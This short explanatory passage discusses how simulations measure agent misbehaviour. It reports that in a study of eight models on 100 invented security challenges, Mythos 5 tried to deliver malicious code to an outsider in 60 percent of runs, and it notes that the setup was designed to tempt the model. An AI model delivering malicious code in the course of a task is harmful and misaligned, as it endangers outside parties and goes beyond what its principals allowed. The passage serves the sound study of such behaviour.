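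Simulations can show how often an agent misbehaves, because the total number of runs is known. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented security challenges, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs. However, each challenge began after several failed attempts at the task, so the figure is the rate in a situation that the researchers had designed to tempt the model.
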